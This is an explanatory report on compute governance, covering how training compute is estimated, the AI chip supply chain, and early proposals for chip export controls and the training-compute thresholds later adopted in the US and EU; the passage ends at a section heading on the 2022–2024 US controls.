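# Early compute governance proposals and their adoption in export controls and training-compute thresholds

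## What is compute, and how can a government regulate it?

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. Compute governance means steering AI development by tracking, allocating or restricting that power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names Tim Hwang's 2018 paper as one of the first to draw attention to hardware's role. Over the next four years, a small group of researchers argued that compute was the easiest AI input for a government to control, since chips are physical goods that officials can count and withhold. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A US executive order in 2023 and the European Union's AI Act in 2024 then attached duties to models trained with more than a set amount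 of computation.

### Measuring computation

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying and adding decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The number of FLOP measures the total amount of computation, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its speed. Papers often write "FLOPs" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, so it is worth checking which one a number refers to.

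The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to calculate total training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Estimation*, a methods page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and models, says large runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent of peak speed. In one example, the European Commission (2025) considers an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. With a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s per chip and half of that achieved, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

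A second method needs no knowledge of the chips at all. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For most such models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI explains where the 6 comes from. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter during training, takes about twice as many, or four, for a total of six.

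Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient test, because Meta published the numbers that most developers keep to themselves. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. So:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure and says it used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each achieving about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or 41 percent of its peak. At that pace, the full cluster would need about 67 days to do the work, and a single H100 would need about 3,000 years.

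The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times that amount. The US executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, about 2.6 times the model's training compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025.

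The rule of thumb works best for "dense" models such as Llama 3.1, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through a small part of the network, so only the parameters in that part count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the formula to one of these models, Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

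### Training a model and running it

Running a trained model to answer a question or write code is called inference. Each use takes far less compute than training. It requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or roughly 800 billion FLOP per token for Llama 3.1 405B. But a service that processed a trillion tokens a day with this model would use as much compute in seven weeks as Meta used to train it.

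Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most of the world's AI compute already went to inference. Companies that build the largest models divide their compute differently. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

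A threshold on training compute measures the computation used to train a model, but not how many copies run afterwards or for whom. A restriction on chips affects both training and running models, because the same hardware usually does both.

### The chip supply chain

Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips. Like its rival AMD, it leaves the manufacturing to other companies. Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. Voronoi's *Ranked* compares the five largest suppliers by converting their chips into the equivalent number of H100s. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about 65.5 percent of the capacity the five shipped, Google for about 22 percent, AMD and Amazon for about 5 percent each, and Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, for 3 percent.

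The next step is fabrication, where the most important company is Taiwan's TSMC. It makes the leading chips of Nvidia, AMD and Google. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5 percent of the market for making chips to other companies' designs, followed by Samsung with 5.9 percent and China's SMIC with 5.4 percent. Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, defines the market more broadly and expects TSMC to hold 44 percent this year. Both figures include chips for phones, cars and other products, and TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is higher than either.

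TSMC in turn depends on suppliers of chipmaking equipment, especially for lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. ASML also sells older machines that use deep ultraviolet light, as do Nikon and Canon of Japan. A chipmaker can make finer patterns with these older machines by printing a layer in several passes, but this takes longer and produces more faulty chips.

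A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data, so makers of AI chips surround it with high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data very quickly. Each H100 in Meta's cluster had 80 gigabytes of this memory. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so holding the model in memory at that precision takes more than ten H100s. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Joining the memory and processor in one package is a separate, demanding step, in which TSMC also leads.

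The finished chips go into data centres, where thousands of them work as one machine. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone holds about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together hold just over 5 percent. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

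AI companies commonly rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and get nearly all of it from cloud companies, which sell time on their chips over a network. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, about a hundred times the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B. Because of renting, a chip can be owned by one company, used by another and located in a different country from either, which complicates any rule about who may have one.

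The supply chain has the fewest companies near its start. One company sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, one dominates advanced fabrication, and three supply the memory. A control on those machines has to bind only one seller, while a control on cloud rental has to reach every provider and its customers. Sastry and colleagues estimated that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips in 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that took part in their study. A government can therefore write rules for these chips that don't affect phones and laptops.

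### Two kinds of rule

Governments use export controls to limit who may obtain hardware. An export licence is permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign buyer. If the rules require a licence, the seller must apply before shipping, and the government may grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also require licences for goods made abroad with American technology, such as a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. BIS decides which chips need a licence mainly by their speed. Its measure, total processing performance, multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles.

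Governments use thresholds for total training compute to determine which models carry legal duties. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The model is also presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings further duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. Sastry and colleagues note a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

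The same order also required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, if its internal network was fast enough. That is roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A cluster at this threshold would take about twelve days at peak speed to perform 10^26 operations, or about a month at the utilisation Meta achieved.

Export controls and training-compute thresholds can apply to different organisations. Meta needs no export licence to fill a data centre in the United States with H100s, but it may have duties in Europe for the model it trains there. If a university laboratory in Beijing wants eight H100s to train a model using a thousandth of the compute that the EU's threshold specifies, the seller still needs a licence to ship them, even though no threshold applies to the model. A company that rents chips in a third country may import nothing, in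 which case a rule about shipments does not apply to it, but every operation it uses in training still counts towards a threshold.

Authorities also learn of breaches of export controls and training-compute thresholds in different ways. A chip shipment leaves evidence in invoices, customs records and the chips themselves, whereas the developer calculates a training run's FLOP total from records it keeps itself.

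### Timeline, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | Tim Hwang publishes *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. |
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. |
| 17 October 2023 | BIS updates the restrictions. |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden issues Executive Order 14110, with a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. |
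| 1 August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110. |
| 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models begin to apply. |
| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, a state law on frontier AI with a threshold of 10^26 operations. |
| 8 December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. |
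| 2 August 2026 | The European Commission gains the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose AI models with fines. |

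## Why did researchers before October 2022 think compute was the most governable input?

Building an advanced AI model takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. The early proposals, meaning work on compute governance published before the export controls of October 2022, singled out compute as the input that governments could most easily control. None of them set the reasoning out formally, but it amounts to this:

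1. Models trained with more compute are more capable.
2. Governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or talent.
3. So governments that want to steer AI should act through compute.

Even if compute is both important and easy to control, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a developer cut off from compute might still reach the same capability by another route. Much of the serious disagreement is about this possibility.

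### Why more compute seemed to mean better models

The best-known evidence for the first premise came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the compute used to train well-known AI systems and found that the amount used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. The post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), but OpenAI later corrected it to 3.4 months. If compute had followed Moore's law, the trend for chips to double in power about every two years, it would have grown about sevenfold.

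The post also showed that an outsider could estimate training compute from published details. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition model at the start of the trend, trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. Multiplying the cards' combined peak speed by the running time and an assumed utilisation of 33 percent gives about 5 × 10^17 FLOP. Counting the operations in the network gives nearly the same answer. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the other end of the trend, took more than 10^23 FLOP.

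In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues gave a stronger reason to think that compute caused the progress rather than just growing alongside it. Their "scaling laws" for language models show that the error a model makes in predicting the next word falls smoothly as its compute, data and parameters increase. Sastry and colleagues caution that these laws are better for forecasting prediction error than for forecasting particular skills, some of which appear suddenly.

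OpenAI wanted policymakers to prepare for much more capable systems and to consider more funding for academic research, but it did not argue for controlling compute. It also listed important results that had needed very little compute, including the Transformer, the design behind most of today's large language models. The 2017 work that introduced it took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total, and anyone could read the paper. A limit on large training runs would not have prevented the invention, though it would have restricted what people could do with it.

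### Why hardware looked easier to control

In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Hwang (2018) concluded that hardware was more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and less able to escape regulation. Nvidia had 72.8 percent of the market for graphics processors in late 2017, and TSMC had 59 percent of contract chipmaking in 2016. About three-quarters of the world's advanced fabrication capacity was in South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and China. The United States also already had a legal process for reviewing exports of some high-performance computers.

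Hwang also expected compute to matter more over time, because developers could use it to generate training data. A system that learns by playing against itself, or in a simulated world, produces examples that its developer would otherwise have to collect.

By 2021, people working on AI governance were using the claim that compute was the most governable input as a starting point. In *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, a list of projects from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anderljung and Carlier (2021) called compute easier to govern than talent, ideas or data because it is detectable, since it uses energy and takes up space, and because its supply chain is very concentrated. Heim (2021), in *Transformative AI and Compute*, cited them for the claim and added that compute can be quantified in a way that data and algorithms can't. Both passages are short. The first introduces a set of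 open questions, and Heim described his series as a research trial that took roughly 300 hours.

Sastry and colleagues, a group that included both Heim and Anderljung, gave the argument its standard form in 2024. They named four properties and scored each input to AI on them:

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply chain concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
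| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

The scores are the authors' judgements, not measurements. Three of the four properties were already in print by 2021. Anderljung and Carlier had discussed detectability and concentration, and OpenAI and Heim had discussed quantifiability. Excludability, the ability to keep someone from using a thing, had no label yet, but Heim took it for granted when he described a rough consensus among AI governance researchers on restricting compute for "less cautious actors". He also thought it somewhat likely that within the next decades governments would tighten export rules on AI hardware, and perhaps class it legally as a weapon. The 2024 paper organised an argument that its authors had been making before the export controls, so the argument is hard to dismiss as hindsight.

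**Detectability.** Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster with 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, networking or storage. Its owner needs a large building, permits and a power supply, and satellites can photograph the site. Compute became detectable only because training runs grew so much; nobody could have found the two graphics cards used to train AlexNet. A satellite image of a data centre also doesn't show which model, if any, is training inside.

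**Compute is excludable.** Whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and two people can't use the same computing capacity at once. Algorithms are harder to restrict. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. But a customer turned away by one compute supplier may find another. Anderljung and Carlier point to the social network Parler, which Amazon's cloud business dropped in early 2021. It was back online with a different provider about a month later.

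An official can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speed. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts, for example, vary by field and favour older researchers.

Supply chain concentration makes the other properties easier to use, because a regulator has few companies to watch. It also makes a control harder to get around quickly. Extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new supplier can't appear in a year or two. But most countries host no critical step of the chain, so the advice that governments should act through compute applied in practice only to the United States and a handful of others.

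### Does controlling compute control capability?

The four properties describe hardware. They support the claim that a government can keep chips from a developer, but they don't show that this would stop the developer from building a dangerous model.

Developers can get around compute limits by using better algorithms, which steadily reduce the compute a given capability requires, or by building narrower models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 used. If a specialised model of that size could help design a pathogen, a rule aimed at the largest training runs would miss it.

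Another way is to take a model that someone else has trained. A trained model's parameters, or weights, are stored in a file that others can copy and run without repeating the training. Sastry and colleagues rate trained models "low" on detectability. They also describe researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's openly available Llama 2 Chat.

Anderljung and Carlier had anticipated some of this in 2021, when they expected compute governance to be insufficient if small amounts of compute could do great harm, if developers could spread a computation untraceably across many places, or if most of the harm came from governments that made their own chips. In a comment under the series, Heim stood by the view that publicly funded research groups would fall behind without large compute budgets, but said he would change his mind if evidence showed that algorithms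 were the stronger driver of progress.

The best reply to these objections came later, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, which distinguishes relative from absolute capability. Greater efficiency lets more people reach any fixed level of capability. But the richest developers also benefit from it, and they will stay ahead as long as extra compute keeps improving capability. A government that controls compute can therefore influence who reaches the frontier first, even though it can't stop others from getting there later. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly expects a few companies to be at the frontier and their capabilities to spread rapidly to others.

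This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it defends a narrower claim than the original one.

Control over compute directly affects relative capability, which is what matters if the concern is one country's lead over another. It only delays the arrival of a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the length of the delay depends on how fast efficiency improves.

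Controlling compute can also make later controls less effective. Hwang warned that the leverage might not last, partly because anxiety about access to hardware would encourage research into methods that need less of it. Anderljung and Carlier favoured using the chip bottleneck sparingly because heavy use could push China to invest in its own chip industry.

Most industries face rules on how people use the finished product, but Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for regulating AI's inputs. Regulators can't find every copy of a model once it has spread, and some harms, such as a self-spreading computer virus, would reach far beyond the place where the model runs. These are good reasons to act before or during training for the most severe risks, but weak ones for ordinary harms such as fraud or bad medical advice, where a regulator can punish the offender afterwards.

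### The comparison with uranium

Anderljung and Carlier suggested drawing lessons from controls on nuclear materials, and Sastry and colleagues developed the comparison. A bomb-maker needs enriched uranium, which is scarce, expensive to produce and measurable in quality. Inspectors track it from the mine to the enrichment plant using serial numbers, seals, cameras and visits. An AI developer needs advanced chips, which inspectors could in principle track from the factory to the data centre. Chips even have the advantage that some steps in their supply chain have only one manufacturer, while each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

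The analogy between chips and uranium is inexact. A chip is more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the uranium itself, because it does the processing. Chips are also harder to detect at a port because they emit no radiation. And a cluster of AI chips has far more uses than highly enriched uranium.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails most seriously because a model's weights can be copied. Knowing how a nuclear weapon works has often not been enough to build one, because the material is so hard to get, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can skip the expensive training. Physics also sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute needed to reach a given capability. The nuclear record therefore shows that states can track a scarce physical input for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that tracking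 compute would stop AI capabilities from spreading.

### Could the growth in compute last?

Some contemporaries doubted the first premise, or at least doubted that it would continue to hold. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post revised in 2019, Garfinkel observed that OpenAI's data could easily support the opposite of the usual reading. If the progress of those years required a 300,000-fold increase in compute, then each unit of compute had contributed less than people thought, and progress would slow when compute growth slowed. Ryan Carey had argued in 2018 that compute growth so far above Moore's law could not continue for many years.

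In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had also produced the most detailed case for chip controls, reported that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is only about double the multiple AlphaGo Zero had reached in 2017, so the growth trend OpenAI had described may already have broken. Lohn and Musser calculated that if the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every graphics processor in every data centre for three years. They expected researchers to rely more on efficiency and specialised applications, and less on ever more compute.

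CSET later cited a survey of more than 400 AI researchers as evidence that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever" policymakers wanted, since talent was probably a bigger constraint for most of those surveyed. The survey is a good reason not to treat compute as the key to AI in general, but it is weaker evidence about the few companies that train the largest models, which were the focus of the early proposals.

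Lohn and Musser were right that the old rate could not last. If training compute had kept growing tenfold a year from AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run of mid-2025 would have used around 10^31 FLOP. The largest that Epoch AI knew of by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26, more than ten thousand times less. But growth continued at a slower pace, which Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts at fivefold a year for frontier language models, a doubling every 5.2 months. Companies have not turned away from using ever more compute, and they have kept spending as though the first premise were true.

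The limits Lohn and Musser described may only have been delayed. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as the compute used in frontier training runs. Developers have covered part of the difference by training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that frontier training runs will reach that length around 2027. After that, developers would need to add chips faster to sustain the growth in training compute. In 2018, OpenAI thought absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware of every kind. Capital spending on AI alone is now approaching that figure, according to Epoch AI.

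## What did the early proposals ask governments to do?

A government that wants to use compute as a policy lever has to choose whether to target the machines that make chips, the chips themselves or the people who use them. The most detailed advice came from Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn, who wrote a series of papers for CSET and the Brookings Institution between December 2019 and January 2021. They mostly recommended targeting the chipmaking machines.

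*U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) reviewed the export controls already in force that October. Sellers needed a licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, but not to ship graphics processors, the chips most developers used to train AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided licence applications case by case and approved most of them, and American sales of chipmaking equipment to China more than doubled between 2014 and 2019. BIS was much stricter with buyers on its Entity List, such as Huawei, which needed special permission to buy American goods.

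### Why Flynn wanted equipment controls first

Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, recommended controls on the equipment used to make AI chips, but described the chips themselves as "not yet a promising target". Flynn argued that controls on general-purpose AI software would fail, because companies give it away for commercial reasons, and would also drive researchers out of the United States. Existing rules already covered militarily sensitive data and some surveillance software.

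Flynn's case for leaving chips until later is about import substitution, in which a country replaces foreign goods with its own. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. While Chinese companies can buy the best foreign chips, they have little reason to buy worse ones made at home.
2. A ban on foreign chips sends those customers to Chinese chipmakers, which gain revenue and experience.
3. If the chipmakers can still import equipment, they can use the money to build better factories.
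4. Their chips eventually replace the imports. The ban then denies China very little, and the United States has lost both the sales and the influence it had as a supplier.
5. Controlling equipment first breaks the chain at the third step. Chinese chipmakers may have money and customers, but they can't build advanced factories. China keeps importing chips, and its suppliers can refuse particular buyers.

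Flynn's example is the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. When US export controls stopped Intel from supplying Xeon processors for it, China used a local design, the SW26010. TaihuLight was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years. According to Flynn, the ban gave Chinese chip companies hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would have earned. They may even have made the SW26010 on imported American equipment, though Flynn could not establish which factory produced it.

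The case shows that a buyer can still get computing power despite a chip ban. It is weaker evidence that the ban prompted Chinese engineers to develop the substitute. According to Flynn, the speed record came less than eighteen months after the ban. Designing a new processor usually takes longer than that, so the engineers had probably started before the ban.

Equipment controls could also backfire by pushing China to make its own equipment, but Flynn thought that would be much harder. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held about 94 percent of the equipment market, and ASML could not keep up with orders for its leading lithography machines, even at $116 million each. Flynn added that existing equipment controls had not led to much import substitution. But officials usually granted licences for equipment a generation or two behind the best, so the controls gave buyers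 little reason to replace it.

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) gave Flynn's view better support. Khan judged that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade, mainly because it lacked engineers with hands-on experience. In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), Khan kept roughly the same timetable but allowed for a surprise. The Chinese company SMEE was planning a lithography machine for 28-nanometre chips, though Khan expected it to work at less than a third of the speed of the leading machines. China had put only 8 percent of an initial $12.7 billion in chip subsidies into equipment and materials. This made it look likely that China would remain dependent, but a ban would give Beijing an obvious reason to raise that share.

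### Which machines, and which allies?

*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020), which Brookings published in April, proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan deny licences to export to China any lithography machines able to make chips at 45 nanometres (nm) or below. The figure names a generation of chipmaking technology, or node, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. The Dutch government had recently declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, so the larger change would have been to stop sales to China of argon fluoride immersion machines, the most advanced deep ultraviolet type, which ASML and Nikon make.

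They calculated that the controls could reduce Chinese companies' share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent. Measured by the number of transistors produced, which gives more weight to advanced chips, the share would fall from 3 to 0.2 percent.

These figures come from subtracting all of China's capacity at 45 nm and below, on the assumption that the machines already in Chinese factories would wear out and that nobody there could keep them running. Khan and Flynn cite Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2018. Its foreign suppliers withdrew their staff, and its new $6 billion factory stopped work. But Jinhua was still installing its equipment at the time, so the case is better evidence about opening a factory without foreign help than about keeping an established one going.

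In 2021, Khan called the loss of existing capacity "more speculative" and compared four possible cut-offs:

| Control equipment for chips at or below | Cost of chips just outside the cut-off, relative to 5 nm chips | Projected Chinese spending on the controlled equipment, 2021 | Khan's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 25 times | $9.6 billion | Moderately effective in the near term, since China already has substantial capacity |
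| 28 nm | 13 times | $7.5 billion | Highly effective in at least the near term |
| 16 nm | 5 times | $1.1 billion | Highly effective in the medium or long term |
| 5 nm | Less than twice | $0 | Hard for China to overcome, but may have too little effect on its capacity |

The 45 nm cut-off would leave China with the worst chips, but it would also cost equipment makers the most sales and cover the machines China was closest to making itself. Khan thought a cut-off of 28 or 16 nm would work for longer.

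The wording of an export rule could matter as much as its nanometer threshold. In December 2020, the United States adopted a policy of normally refusing SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, any equipment "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm or below. Khan pointed out that nearly all the American equipment that makes such chips also makes 14 nm ones, so the stricter policy applied to almost nothing.

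Khan advised that all the countries producing an item should control it together or not at all. The existing forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, had 42 members, including Russia, and could be slow to reach agreement. Khan proposed a smaller group of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. If the Dutch would not restrict lithography, the United States and Japan could lead controls on other equipment, such as advanced etching tools.

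Allied companies could lose substantial revenue under the controls. In 2019, Khan found that six leading equipment makers earned between 15 and 30 percent of their revenue in China, and warned that controls might push companies to move operations abroad or lead China to retaliate. The later papers were more optimistic about revenue because they expected world demand for chips to stay the same, so factories elsewhere would eventually expand and buy the machines that China could not. To cover the losses until then, Khan suggested research funding equal to each company's lost gross margin, meaning its lost revenue minus the production costs it would save.

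The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body created by Congress, gave similar advice. Its 2019 interim report recommended unilateral and multilateral controls to protect hardware advantages, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment", as quoted by the law firm MassPoint. The final report's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) more specifically asked the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption of denial for exports of extreme ultraviolet and argon fluoride immersion machines, meaning that officials would refuse a licence unless there was a good reason to grant it. The commissioners wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in designing and making advanced chips.

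### Continued chip sales, with exceptions

None of these authors recommended a general ban on selling AI chips to China. Khan wanted chip exports for peaceful, commercial purposes to continue even after equipment controls had worked. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state gave its own chip industry about $15 billion a year in subsidies. A general ban could shift much of that private spending to Chinese chipmakers.

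The second stage of the plan therefore made exceptions through end-use controls, which forbid sales for a particular purpose, such as designing weapons, and end-user controls, which forbid sales to a particular buyer, such as the Chinese military. Khan proposed refusing chips to the Chinese state, supercomputing centres, human-rights violators and companies working with the military. If allies would not cooperate, the United States could use the foreign direct product rule to restrict chips made abroad with American equipment. It had already done so against Huawei in 2020, and TSMC had complied.

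According to Khan and Flynn, broader chip controls might be inadvisable until equipment controls had limited China's capacity. They set no measurable test for this, so it is unclear when a government following their advice should move on to the broader controls.

Narrow controls also depend on knowing where chips end up. Khan noted that the US Defense Department uses less than 1 percent of the world's chips and thought the Chinese military was unlikely to use much more. Refusing to supply the Chinese military would cost sellers little, but it could use a few front companies to get what it needed from the much larger civilian trade. The NSCAI commissioners conceded that end-use controls would not stop determined adversaries. They proposed these controls mainly to keep American companies from assisting human-rights abuses. Under their proposal, companies selling high-end AI chips to China would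 have to certify that buyers would not use them for designated abuses, such as mass surveillance.

### Tracking chips and checking developers' claims

The commissioners also wanted those companies to report their sales to BIS every quarter, listing buyers and quantities. Khan proposed a broader system for the chips used to train advanced AI. Sellers would report exports to countries of concern, and re-exports and transfers within those countries, so officials could follow some chips beyond their first buyer. This came closer to a chip registry, which would record who holds each advanced chip and where. Neither proposal included a way to check the reports against the chips themselves.

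Remote access was another gap, because a Chinese organisation could set up a shell company in the United States and rent chips there that it was not allowed to import. Khan suggested that cloud companies check the identity and plans of anyone making a very large purchase, and that the government require a licence for remote access wherever exporting the same chips would need one. The paper did not settle how large a purchase should count or which law would apply.

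*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and many colleagues from universities, AI companies and research institutes, proposed ways for outsiders to check what AI developers said about their own systems. Among other things, it recommended that industry and academia develop security features for AI chips or agree on good ways to use existing ones. One example is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps a program and its data private and can produce a signed statement identifying the software it is running. An outsider who trusts the chip's manufacturer can verify the signature without seeing the developer's data.

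Brundage and colleagues also asked one or more AI laboratories to closely measure the compute used in a single project and report whether others could adopt the method. They asked governments to fund more computing power for academics, who could then test companies' claims. Neither they nor Khan, Flynn or the commission proposed a legal duty to report large training runs.

### Three different aims

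The first aim was to keep democracies ahead. Flynn warned of substantial security risks if they lost their lead in AI, and the commission set a target of staying two generations ahead. NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, the summary of the same chapter, recommends export controls partly to slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries. In 2021, Khan added supply-chain security as an aim, because only 10 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity was still in the United States.

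In the Brookings paper, Khan and Flynn focus most on preventing military or repressive use, and they discuss hypersonic and nuclear weapons as well as surveillance. Flynn and the commission also wrote about human rights.

The export-control papers give much less space to making AI development safer. The clearest example is a one-page box in Khan's 2021 paper, which proposed restricting chips for actors whose unsafe or unethical AI development could start a race in which everyone neglects safety. Safety was more central for Brundage and colleagues, and Heim's interest in limiting the compute of "less cautious actors" also concerned safety.

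These aims can conflict. Suppose a company in Shanghai wants 10,000 advanced chips to train a shopping assistant. A government trying to preserve a lead might refuse, while one concerned only with weapons and surveillance would probably allow the sale. A government concerned with safety would need to know how carefully the company works, and it would need to know the same about a company in California, where export controls would not help.

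Khan advised against using export controls for purely economic goals, but also suggested that the United States offer to drop the stricter controls if China ended its chip subsidies. That offer would make sense if the controls were meant to offset the subsidies, but it would be strange if they were meant to keep chips out of weapons.

The table lists the main recommendations and the aim each one chiefly served.

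| Measure | What the authors recommended | Who recommended it | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment controls | Normally refuse licences to sell China advanced lithography machines, and consider other chipmaking equipment | Flynn; Khan and Flynn; Khan; NSCAI | Keep a lead and preserve China's dependence on imported chips |
| Chip controls | Avoid a general ban; limit China's chipmaking capacity first, then restrict selected sales | Flynn; Khan and Flynn; Khan | Keep influence over how China uses chips |
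| End-use and end-user controls | Refuse chips for weapons, mass surveillance and similar uses, while allowing civilian sales | Flynn; Khan and Flynn; Khan; NSCAI, for human-rights abuses | Prevent military or repressive use |
| Allied coordination | Agree on equipment licensing with the Netherlands and Japan; Khan also wanted a new forum of chip-producing countries | Khan and Flynn; Khan; NSCAI | Stop other suppliers from filling the gap |
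| Reporting of large training runs | No legal duty; laboratories should measure one project's compute in detail | Brundage and colleagues | Make developers' claims checkable |
| Chip tracking | Require regular reports of AI chip sales, including buyers and quantities | Khan; NSCAI | Detect unsafe or repressive use |
| Limits on remote access | Vet large cloud customers and require licences for some of them | Khan | Stop buyers from evading chip controls |
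| Secure hardware | Develop security features for AI chips or agree on how to use existing ones | Brundage and colleagues | Make developers' claims checkable |

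## What did the US export controls of 2022 to 2024 restrict?
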